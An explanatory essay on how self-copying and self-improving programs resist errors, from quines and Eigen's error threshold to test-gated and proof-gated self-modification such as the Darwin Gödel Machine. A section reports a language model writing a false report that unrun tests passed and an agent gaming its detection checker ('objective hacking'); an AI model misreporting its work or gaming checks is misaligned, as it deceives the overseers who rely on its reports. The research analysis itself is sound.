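Even when the voter works correctly, the chance that the program's description is still correct falls with each generation. If the program rewrites all three copies from the result of each vote, that chance falls to 50% after 23 generations. With five copies, an error occurs only if three copies have wrong bytes at the same position, and the chance takes about 6,900 generations to fall to 50%.

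If the program never rewrites the copies, errors build up in all of them. After 100 generations, each of three copies has nearly 10% of its bytes wrong, and a vote among them leaves about 250 bytes wrong. Gács (1986) makes the general point that stored information decays unless a system actively maintains it.

### Quines that survive a deletion

Some programmers have tried to protect the voter as well by writing "radiation-hardened" quines, which still print the original text after losing any single character. Storing the description twice helps, because a deletion shortens only one copy and the program can use the longer one. But the missing character may come from the code that compares the lengths, or it may be a quotation mark that the interpreter needs to read the file. The programmer therefore has to duplicate the working code too, and arrange the syntax so that the interpreter accepts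 every version with one character missing.

A quine that tolerates the loss of one character still needs every other character and the interpreter to stay intact. That is a reasonable requirement for a short program. If each character of a 100-character quine disappears with probability 0.001, tolerating one loss raises the chance of a correct copy from 0.905 to 0.995. With 10,000 characters, the chance rises only from 0.000045 to 0.0005, because a copy loses ten characters on average.

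### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann asked whether a machine could do without any trusted part. *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) states the usual form of the problem, which is to take a system that computes something with some probability of error and design a reliable system that performs the same computation with the same types of component.

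Von Neumann's lectures, published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), deal with circuits of simple logic gates, each of which gives a wrong output with some fixed probability. The circuits carry each signal on a bundle of wires instead of a single wire. Many gates then take majorities among the wires, which brings a bundle that is mostly right closer to full agreement. These gates also make mistakes, but a few wrong wires do little harm because the next set of gates corrects them.

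Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise the result as showing that enough redundancy drives the probability of error towards zero. However, the answer has to remain on a bundle of lines, because a single final gate would still err at its own fixed rate, however good its inputs were.

The wiring must stay intact. A fault in this model makes a gate give a wrong output, but it never connects the gate to a different wire. The gates must also fail independently, and rarely enough that each round of voting removes more errors than it adds.

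A program in a faulty memory is closer to a cellular automaton, where the whole machine consists of cell states that an error can change. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács studies grids in which any cell may take a wrong state at any step. He starts with the task of storing one bit, such as whether all cells were 0 or all were 1 at the start. A finite grid of this kind always loses the bit eventually, so the aim is to find a rule under which larger grids keep it for longer, without limit.

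Every cell has to help correct errors, because two computers that are only compared now and then will both develop faults between comparisons. Having each cell adopt the majority state of its neighbourhood fails on a one-dimensional row. Noise eventually produces a long run of wrong cells, and a cell at the edge of the run has no local evidence about which side is wrong.

The task is easier in two dimensions. Andrei Toom found a rule in which each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. An island of wrong cells then shrinks from its north-eastern corner, where both of those neighbours are correct. Gács describes how a three-dimensional automaton can use this rule to run any one-dimensional computation reliably. Nobody could build such an automaton at arbitrary size, though, because error correction generates heat in every cell, and each cell would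 need its own path for that heat to escape.

For a one-dimensional row of cells, Gács uses a hierarchy of simulated automata. Each block of cells acts as a single cell of a second automaton, whose cells form blocks that simulate a third, and so on. If damage occurs at one level with probability ε, it occurs at the next with probability of roughly ε², because it takes about two separate faults close together to make a block fail. If the rate at the first level were one in a thousand, the rates at the next two would be about one in a million and one in a trillion.

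The hierarchy exists only in the states of the cells, so errors damage it too. Incomplete blocks erase themselves, and neighbouring blocks rebuild them. For tasks that need little input, such as remembering one bit, the row can start with every cell in the same state and form the hierarchy as it runs, which Gács calls self-organisation.

His proof requires that faults change the states of cells but never the rule that updates them, which contains all the instructions for voting, erasing and rebuilding. In an ordinary computer, the corresponding instructions may sit in the same memory as everything else. The theorem then applies only if something protects them from faults, as with the 30-byte voter.

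### Recovery from any state

Gács's blocks also have to recover after a burst of errors has scrambled them completely. This property is called self-stabilisation, and engineers use it for networks as well as grids. In *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation*, Viroli, Audrito and colleagues (2017) study devices that repeatedly exchange values with their neighbours. They call a network self-stabilising if, once disturbances stop, it reaches a unique final state in finite time, and this state depends only on the current inputs and connections.

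Suppose a network of temperature sensors should report the lowest current reading. If each device keeps the lowest value it has received so far, a single false reading of −40 degrees stays forever, because the devices keep repeating it to one another. Viroli and colleagues use this method, called finding a minimum by gossip, as their example of one that cannot recover. If the devices instead pass their current readings along set paths to a collection point, the false value disappears soon after the faulty sensor recovers.

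The program on each device must stay intact, and the disturbances must stop long enough for the network to recover. The definition also does not specify how the network behaves during recovery, which may matter if the network controls a machine.

A self-stabilising system reaches a final state that does not depend on its past, so it cannot preserve anything that exists only in its state. A self-reproducing program of this kind can restore a damaged self-description only if a sound copy survives elsewhere, either in its inputs or in a part of the program that damage cannot reach. It would lose any improvement it had made to itself and recorded only in working memory.

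### Eigen's error threshold

A population of copies can sometimes do without error correction, because damaged copies may reproduce more slowly and die out. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a self-copying molecule could be under this kind of selection. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) reviews the mathematics.

Consider sequences of N characters, each of which changes with probability q when a sequence is copied. One of them, the master sequence, leaves σ offspring for every one that any other sequence leaves. A fraction (1 − q)^N of its offspring are exact copies. When the master is rare, it can increase its share of the population only if

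σ(1 − q)^N > 1.

Taking logarithms gives N < ln σ / (−ln(1 − q)), and since −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small, the maximum length is about

ln σ / q.

For an advantage of σ = 10 and an error rate of 0.001, the maximum length is 2.303 / 0.001, or about 2,300 characters. In longer sequences, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the population spreads almost evenly over all possible sequences. Bratus and colleagues compare the formula with a numerical calculation for sequences of length 100 with the same tenfold advantage. The formula gives a critical error rate of 0.0227, very close to where their numerical results change sharply.

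The maximum length grows only with the logarithm of the selective advantage, so stronger selection helps little. Raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, and a 10,000-byte program with an error rate of 0.001 would need an advantage of about 22,000. Reducing errors is much more effective. A three-way vote, which lowers the error rate to 0.000003, would raise the maximum for a tenfold advantage to about 770,000 bytes, if the voter kept working correctly and the extra storage did not slow reproduction.

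The earliest molecules were copied without proofreading. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives an error rate of 0.01 to 0.001 per site for such copying, which limits sequences to about 100 to 1,000 sites. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the resulting paradox, in which sequences had to stay short without enzymes to correct copying errors, but encoding those enzymes requires a long sequence. A programmer who adds error-correcting code to a replicator has a milder version of this problem, because the new code adds to the length that has to survive copying.

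Staying below the threshold keeps the master in the population, but most members may still be faulty. In Eigen's model, the master's share settles at (σ(1 − q)^N − 1) / (σ − 1), where σ is the master's advantage, q is the error rate and N is the length. If σ = 10, q = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the length is less than half the maximum, yet the master's share is only about 30% and the other 70% of members contain at least one error.

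The formula also depends on some strong assumptions:

- Every sequence other than the master is equally inferior, however slight its damage.
- Later errors never turn a damaged sequence back into the master.
- Errors strike each character independently and at the same rate.

Bratus and colleagues stress that the formula holds only for this single-peak pattern of fitness and that some other patterns have no threshold. *Natural selection. III* gives a rough condition for errors that do partial harm: length × error rate × harm per error must stay below 1, where 1 is the maximum fitness. If each error reduces fitness by 10% and the error rate is 0.001, the length must stay below 10,000.

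*Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies Eigen's idea to a population of evolving programs. The equations treat the population as infinite, but the paper reports that the predicted threshold also works for finite populations.

This kind of selection cannot protect a single program that keeps replacing itself. The correct version has no competitors to outbreed, so σ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Even in a population, selection favours whatever reproduces fastest. If an error removes a slow safety check and so lets the program copy itself sooner, the damaged version becomes the new master.

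### Replicators under mutation

Eigen's formula counts every character as equally vital. In a real program some characters do more than others, and the design of the copying routine determines how many of them it needs. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tested this with programs of 32 bytes for the Z80, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They compared three ways of copying:

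- **LDIR** uses one instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The routine takes 4 bytes, and random bytes fill the other 28.
- **LDD** uses an instruction that copies one byte at a time, so it also needs a loop. The routine takes 11 bytes.
- **Load–Push** uses a long series of instructions that each copy two bytes. It takes up all 32 bytes.

In each cycle, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen byte with a random value and ran the program next to 32 empty bytes. The resulting program went into the next cycle. A trial succeeded if the second half of memory exactly matched the first at the end of the last cycle. They ran 100 trials for each design with one, four and eight cycles.

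LDIR was the most robust at every level and Load–Push the least. All the differences were statistically significant, though the gap between LDD and Load–Push after eight cycles was only barely so (adjusted p = 0.042). The sizes of the routines explain much of this order. A random hit misses the 4 bytes of the LDIR routine with probability 28/32, so all eight hits miss it about 34% of the time, compared with about 3% for LDD and zero for Load–Push. Actual survival can be higher because some changes to a routine do no harm.

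The test measured whether a program could still copy itself, not whether it still matched the original. After eight cycles, a successful LDIR program might differ from its ancestor in eight of its 28 filler bytes, and it would have copied every change faithfully. If those bytes had held useful code, the changes would have ruined it, and the trial would still have counted as a success.

Cicala and colleagues also ran an evolutionary experiment, starting from 524,288 random programs. Programs that could calculate a given polynomial, such as n² + n, had more chances to interact with others and so to reproduce. Load–Push replicators spread first and LDIR replicators later displaced them, even in runs without the calculation task. In a separate control, the simulator made exact copies of programs, so they needed no copying code and mutation could not disrupt the copying. On average, more than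 96% of these control runs solved the quadratic tasks, compared with roughly 50–60% of runs in which programs had to copy themselves. For cubic tasks, 21.0–30.8% of the control runs succeeded, compared with 3.8–7.0% of the self-copying runs. The researchers attribute the gain to faithful copying and to the space freed for calculation.

A faulty copying routine can cause errors even without random damage. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, looked for replicators in Avida, a simulated world where short programs compete for memory and processor time. They generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and found 6 replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30. They counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. Many other programs divided successfully but produced only sterile offspring.

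LaBar and colleagues then switched off all random errors. The replicators of length 8 copied themselves perfectly, but those of length 15 and 30 did not, and most of them produced offspring shorter than themselves. Their own instructions caused the change, so it would happen identically every time. If such a routine made three stored copies, all three would contain the same mistake, and the vote would not correct it. When the researchers let all 170 replicators evolve with mutation for 1,000 generations, about 3% failed even to double their fitness.

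A separate description did not make a replicator robust either. In *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer*, Hasegawa and McMullin (2013) wrote an Avida program with a stored description and working code to decode and copy it. The vast majority of its single-point mutants could not reproduce. In earlier work, they had found that a single mutation could also turn the program into an ordinary self-copier, which reproduces by inspecting its own text. A test that only checked whether the offspring reproduced would pass this mutant, although it had lost the architecture its designers gave it.

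### How much damage ordinary software tolerates

These replicators are tiny, and larger programs may have more room for harmless changes. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, then ran each program's test suite. The programs had more than 150,000 lines of code in total and included 14 production software projects. On average, 36.8% of the edits left the program passing all its tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

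One reason is that there are many correct ways to do the same thing. A sorting program that splits a list in two and sorts each part can sort the parts in either order, so swapping the two commands that sort them doesn't change the final list.

The result does not apply directly to disk errors, because the edits rearranged existing code, whereas a random change to one character of source code often stops the program from compiling. A program is also less likely to keep working as edits accumulate. If each edit independently had a 36.8% chance of being harmless, a program would still work after four edits less than 2% of the time.

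A damaged program can also pass its tests. Schulte and colleagues found many altered programs that behaved differently from the original but still did what the original's designers intended, and they note that others may not meet the specification. The 36.8% therefore includes harmless edits and edits whose harm no test detected. A self-reproducing program that relied on the same tests would pass the undetected harm on to its successors.

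## Accepting a change because it passes tests

Unlike random damage, a deliberate change can be checked before it takes effect. A proposer, which may be the program itself, writes a changed version of the current program. A gate, such as a test suite or an automatic reviewer, then accepts or rejects the new version. An accepted version replaces the old one and writes the next proposal. Otherwise the old version stays, and the process repeats.

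*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically. It gives every program p a true score J(p), which measures what we actually want from p and may be impossible to compute. A candidate q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). The gate receives the texts of p and q. The paper proves that no gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score where J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise.

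### A candidate that is bad if accepted and good if rejected

Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so that J(p) = 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own text on input 0, runs the gate on the pair (p, q), and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. Its score is 0, so it is not an improvement and the gate is unsound.
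- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1. Its score is 1, so it is an improvement and the gate is incomplete.

The gate always halts, so q always reaches one of these outputs.

The gate gives the same verdict on (p, q) every time, so q either always outputs 0 or always outputs 1, and the gate is wrong about it. A developer who found q could add a line to the gate to handle it, but the new gate would have its own q.

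The argument works for any extensional score under which some program scores higher than another. If all programs had the same score, no change would be an improvement, and a gate that rejected everything would be sound and complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a non-trivial extensional property of q, so no total program can decide it. They count the explicit construction of q as an advance on Rice's theorem, but when that theorem is proved using the recursion theorem, the proof already builds a program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts. Their result about searching for improvements adds more to Rice's theorem than the construction does.

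### Searching for a single improvement

A developer may not need a correct verdict on every candidate, because one good change is enough to make progress. Suppose a searcher receives the current program p and the code of a proposal generator, a program that lists candidates. The searcher always halts and returns either an improvement from the list or "none", and it returns "none" only if the list contains no improvement. Rice's theorem concerns sorting all programs into two groups, so it does not cover the task of finding one example given the generator's code.

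Searching fails too. The recursion theorem provides a generator whose first candidate, q, contains the generator's own code. All its other candidates are copies of p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on p and this generator. It outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 if the searcher returns anything else. There are three possibilities:

- The searcher returns q. Then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement.
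- The searcher returns p, which cannot score higher than itself.
- The searcher answers "none". Then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed an improvement.

The result holds only if the searcher must always halt. If we know that p scores 0, a searcher that is allowed to run forever can run all the candidates in parallel and return the first one that outputs 1. It finds an improvement whenever one exists and otherwise never halts. With the generator above, q and the searcher wait for each other forever, so q scores 0 and there is no improvement to find. But an operator could never be sure that it was time to stop such a search.

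### Gates with randomness, secrets or memory

Real gates are often less predictable than the one in the proof, since an automatic reviewer, for example, may use random numbers. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict on any pair with probability at most 1/3. A deterministic program could then try every sequence of tosses and adopt the majority verdict. That verdict would be right for every pair, so the program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Randomness may keep a proposer from predicting a particular verdict, but it does not let a gate decide anything that a deterministic gate could not.

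Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct q, but q exists even if no one can find it. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time because, as Moser and colleagues note, a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts or from leaked comments.

A proposer that has no information about the gate cannot deliberately build a candidate that contradicts the gate's verdict. Even then, no gate can judge every candidate correctly, because a gate that correctly judged "run M, then output 1" for every program M would solve the halting problem.

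Giving the gate a record of earlier proposals does not help either. The gate may then treat the same candidate differently on different days, but at any given moment its memory is in a fixed state, and with that state fixed it is an ordinary gate with its own q. Dividing the work among several AI agents makes no difference in principle, because a single program can simulate all of them and their messages.

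The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. They do not establish whether people can do better than a computable gate, and a tired reviewer may do worse than a test suite.

### What a time limit restores

Suppose we replace the true score with a bounded score, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps and 0 otherwise. This score is not extensional, because it depends on running time, so neither Rice's theorem nor the argument above applies to it. If we also limit the number of candidates, and the time the generator may spend writing each one, a simple procedure finds an improvement whenever the list contains one:

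1. Run the current program for up to T steps and record its bounded score.
2. Ask the generator for the next candidate, and skip that candidate if the generator exceeds its time limit.
3. Run the candidate for up to T steps. If its bounded score is higher than the current program's, return it.
4. If the list is exhausted, answer "none".

Every step finishes, and the procedure returns only candidates that raise the bounded score. It also never misses such a candidate if the generator produces it in time. Moser and colleagues have published computer-checkable versions of this proof and the two impossibility proofs.

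The self-referential candidate q no longer defeats the search. It cannot finish within T steps, because it would have to run the searcher to the end, and the searcher would have to run q to the end and then do more work, so q's run would have to be longer than itself. The candidate therefore gets a bounded score of 0, and the searcher answers "none", which is correct for the bounded score. But if q keeps running past the limit, it eventually receives the answer "none" and outputs 1, so the searcher has still missed an improvement in the true score.

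The limits can vary between cases, as long as the gate can compute them beforehand. The same approach works for an agent that interacts with an environment if the numbers of steps, possible actions and possible observations are finite, the agent has a time limit for each step, and all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. But an exact calculation can be enormous. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there may be 10²⁰ histories to add up. In practice a tester samples a few of them, which introduces a different kind of error.

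### How the true score can fall while the tests improve

A gate that correctly accepts or rejects every change by the bounded score can still let a program get steadily worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a program given a fixed set of tasks. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually gets right, and the bounded score is the number it gets right within the time limit.

For example, a program might solve all six of its tasks but always take slightly longer than the time limit, so its bounded score is 0. Each update then makes the program solve one of the slow tasks quickly but fail another completely.

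| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the bounded score by 1, but each also lowers the true score by 1. The programs do not refer to themselves or to the gate. A developer who optimises a program for speed could make such an update by accident.

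The loss in this example is limited. Every task that a program solves in time also counts towards its true score, so the true score cannot be lower than the bounded score. A version that solved five of the six tasks in time would have a true score of at least 5. This lower limit no longer holds if the tests measure the wrong thing in some other way, such as by accepting answers that only look correct.

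Moser and colleagues propose keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally testing again with a much longer one. If the longer limit covers the slow answers, the original program scores 6 in the new test and the latest version scores 3. The developer can then go back to the original if someone has kept a copy.

A longer test also has a limit. A test that runs ten times as long as the usual one misses the loss if the slow answers take eleven times as long. Damage can also accumulate between long tests, and a proposer that has learned the schedule may adapt its changes to that schedule. How fast the true score can fall in that case is an open question.

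### Passing by chance

The bounded score in these examples gives the same result every time. Tests of AI agents are usually less consistent. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the tests include only a small sample of the tasks that matter, so a useless change sometimes passes.

Suppose that each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the proposer submits 100 of them, the probability that at least one passes is

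1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

On average, five of the useless changes will pass. To bring the chance of accepting any useless change back down to 5%, the gate would have to pass each one only about once in 2,000 times. A gate that strict would also reject many small but real improvements unless the developer ran far more tests.

When you pick the highest-scoring of many candidates, its score also exaggerates how good it is. If 100 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task and each is tested on 60 tasks, their scores will typically differ from 50% by six or seven percentage points. The highest scorer will get around 66%, although it is no better than the rest.

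### How much a self-modifying learner may change

The more possibilities a learner can choose from, the more evidence it needs to choose well. Learning theory makes this precise using the capacity, or VC dimension, of a model class, which is the set of prediction rules available to a learner. Capacity is the size of the largest set of examples that these rules can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is greater than t" can give any single number either label, but none labels a number "yes" and a larger number "no", so their capacity is 1.

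If a class of rules has finite capacity, a learner can have a guarantee that holds for any source of data. With enough examples, the learner's error will very probably be close to the lowest error of any rule in the class. The number of examples it needs depends on the capacity and the desired accuracy.

A program that modifies itself can also change the class it learns from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that the guarantee survives if and only if the capacity of all the reachable classes taken together has a finite upper limit. In their example, a learner uses a polynomial to separate numbers into two groups, and may raise the degree whenever this improves its results on the available data. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 different numbers, even labels assigned by tossing a coin. If nothing limits the degree,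 no amount of data is enough for the guarantee, and changing the training method while keeping the same class cannot restore it.

The limit has to apply to the union of the classes, not just to each class separately. Suppose an agent writes one fixed prediction program after another. At any moment its class contains a single rule and has capacity 0. But if the agent may write any program, the union contains every computable rule and has infinite capacity. Limiting the program's length solves this problem because it leaves only finitely many programs. There are fewer than 2^80,001 programs of up to 10,000 bytes, and matching every set of labels for n examples takes 2^n different rules, so the capacity is at most 80,000.

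The theorem applies a classical result about a fixed class to everything a self-modifying program might reach. With infinite capacity, no guarantee can hold for every possible source of data, but the program may still learn well from the data it receives. Large neural networks often do much better than this kind of worst-case theory predicts.

Wang and colleagues use the theorem to define a gate that accepts a change only if it meets two requirements. The new model class must lie within a family of limited capacity that the developer chose in advance, and the error on a separate set of examples, the validation set, must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the improvement the developer wants to guarantee. The threshold includes 2ε because the measured error may be too high by ε for the old version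 and too low by ε for the new one. If the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, the true error has very probably fallen by at least τ.

This gate can use the same validation set for any number of proposals, because the bound ε covers every rule in the family at once. The developer must choose the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation set. The gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the initial error is 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

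The cost is the amount of data. For capacity K, n validation examples and a probability δ that the bound fails, ε is roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, K is 100, δ is 0.05 and n is 10,000, then ε is about 0.10. The gate must then demand a measured improvement of more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, about 2 points would be enough. A test on a few dozen tasks cannot provide such a guarantee for any realistic family of programs.

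The examples must also be drawn independently from a source that does not change, but an agent that acts in the world can affect the data it later receives. The program must not be able to weaken the gate either. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that seeks higher scores has an incentive to weaken it. If the program may change its gate, another gate has to check those changes, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

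### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known working system of this kind is the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests.

Their system consists of coding agents, each of which is a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agents can rewrite the Python program but not the model itself. The initial agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of the 80 rounds worked as follows:

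1. The system chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent in the archive had some chance.
2. A language model examined the records of the parent's tests and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tested the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more tasks if it did well enough.
5. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

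The last step is much more lenient than the gates discussed so far. It requires only that an agent can produce further successors, even if the agent is not an improvement. The score affects which agents become parents and which one the researchers finally pick. This leniency was useful, since the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the system made almost no progress.

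The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot, a public collection of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the initial agent solved 20.0% of tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. The most promising agents were scored on 200 tasks. With that many tasks, chance would typically shift a score of 50% by only three or four points, so it cannot explain the gain. Useful changes included a tool for replacing part of a file instead of all of it, and a procedure for attempting a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

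On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system used during its search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full collection. The initial agent scored about the same on both sets, but the best agent scored about seven points lower on the full collection, as one would expect when it was chosen by its score on a small sample.

The researchers assumed that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. To test this, they ran a version in which the initial agent made all the modifications. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.0% on the Polyglot sample, and 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. These results support the assumption, but a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which made the comparison hard to repeat many times.

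The improvements carried over better to some settings than to others. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the initial score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. But the best Polyglot agent did barely better than the initial agent when both used a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the initial agent scored 35.6% and the best agent scored 36.8%.

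### An agent that gamed its own checks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the system to try to correct a fault in the language model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one case, it wrote a command to run six tests and then a false report that all six had passed, without running any of them.

To detect imitated tool use, the researchers inserted markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, based first on whether it avoided such imitations and then on whether it used real tools throughout. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 and another reached a perfect 2.0.

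A high score does not prove that an agent has solved the problem. An agent could, for example, stop the markers from appearing in the record. The model would then have no markers to copy, and the detector would find nothing even if the model kept inventing results. The researchers report a case of what they call objective hacking, in which an agent raised its score without achieving the purpose of the task. They had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that such cases were more frequent when the code was visible. This fits the theoretical result about secrecy, which can make gaming less common without preventing it.

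The main system had some protection against tampering. Agents worked in isolated environments with time limits, and they could not change the archive or the procedure for choosing parents. The researchers found no sign of malicious behaviour. But they warn that selecting only for benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities that the benchmarks do not measure, and that these vulnerabilities could worsen over later generations.

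### Later systems and their benchmarks

An agent's own score only imperfectly predicts how well its descendants will perform, so the Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) combines each agent's results with those of all its descendants. If an agent solved 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 40, the system scores it as 35 of 50. It also gives agents with few results a chance of being selected. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem about this system that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-term value of each agent's descendants would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. The system only estimates that value from a limited number of tests, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

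*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also surveys recent work on systems that edit their code while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools for itself during a task.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent more information about its failures before it changes its code. The agent can compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this against the Huxley–Gödel Machine, using the same language model, the same initial agent and 200 test runs for each.

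On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the initial agent solved 68.3%, the Huxley version 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%. The two evolved agents differ by only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The initial agent already outscored the best Darwin agent of 2025, though on a different selection of tasks, so differences in scores across years mostly reflect improvements in the underlying language models. The differences were much larger on Polyglot, where the initial agent scored 50.8%, Huxley 77.9% and Mendel about 93%.

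Liu and colleagues tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that had not been used to evolve them. The Huxley agent's score fell from the initial 16.7% to 13.3%, despite its gain of 27 points on Polyglot. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the Polyglot gain clearly did not carry over. The Mendel agent's score rose to 26.7%. The researchers could do only a few independent runs, and they caution that better information about failures does not guarantee a correct change.

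Other recent systems alter the gate or the procedure around it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE² accepts a modification to itself only after a hidden evaluation. Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system that can change more of its gate or the surrounding procedure can rely less on guarantees that require a fixed gate.

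The benchmarks are becoming less useful. When Liu and colleagues combined their evolved Polyglot agent with a stronger language model, it solved all but 7 of the full collection's 225 tasks (96.9%), so a gate that uses Polyglot can now detect little further improvement. SWE-bench Verified leaves more room for improvement, but its tasks are public, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models had probably seen them in training. A model may then reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out, and faulty tests can also make the score less accurate.

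## Accepting a change because it is proved safe

A test suite checks only a limited number of inputs, so a bad change can pass it, whereas a proof can cover every input. For example, nobody can test a number-doubling program on every whole number, but one line of algebra shows that its output is always even.

### A gate that checks proofs

In a proof-gated system, the proposer submits a new program together with a formal proof that it meets the specification. A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement either is an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The gate checks the list line by line and confirms that the last statement is that the new program meets the specification.

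Finding the proof may take a person years or a computer an enormous search, but the proposer does that work. The gate only checks the proof, so it can be a small program. Code that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code.

If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true ones, the last line of every accepted proof is true, and the gate is sound. Some of the axioms describe the computer and must be true of the actual machine. A typical one is that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. A disk error or a stray particle can make this axiom false, and then a program with a valid proof may still fail.

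A proof gate with true axioms cannot be complete. The earlier example replaced a long program P with a shorter program Z that always outputs 0, which is an improvement if both compute the same function. Suppose now that P, on input y, runs a program e on an input x for y steps and outputs 1 if e has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Replacing P with Z is then an improvement exactly when e never halts on x.

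If every such improvement had a proof, we could solve the halting problem by running e on x while generating all possible proofs, shortest first. Either the run would halt, or we would find a proof that Z can replace P. No program can solve the halting problem, so some of these improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a programmer could add any finite number of missing cases to the procedure as a list. Adding more true axioms would still leave some improvements without a proof, because the same argument applies to the larger system, provided that a program can list its axioms.

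### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a complete design for a self-modifying program that changes its code only when a proof justifies the change. The machine has a single lifetime, divided into time steps. Its initial software consists of a proof searcher and a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's lifetime.

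The machine reasons from six kinds of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory.
- Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to actions. One might state that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward.
- Environment axioms describe what the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling text.
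- Initial-state axioms describe the contents of memory at the first step, including the software itself.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The software therefore contains a description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that quines are.

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by calling fixed instructions, which append an axiom, apply an inference rule to earlier lines, or record the contents of part of the memory at a stated time. The instructions never add an invalid line, so the finished proof needs no separate check. Recording the memory is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

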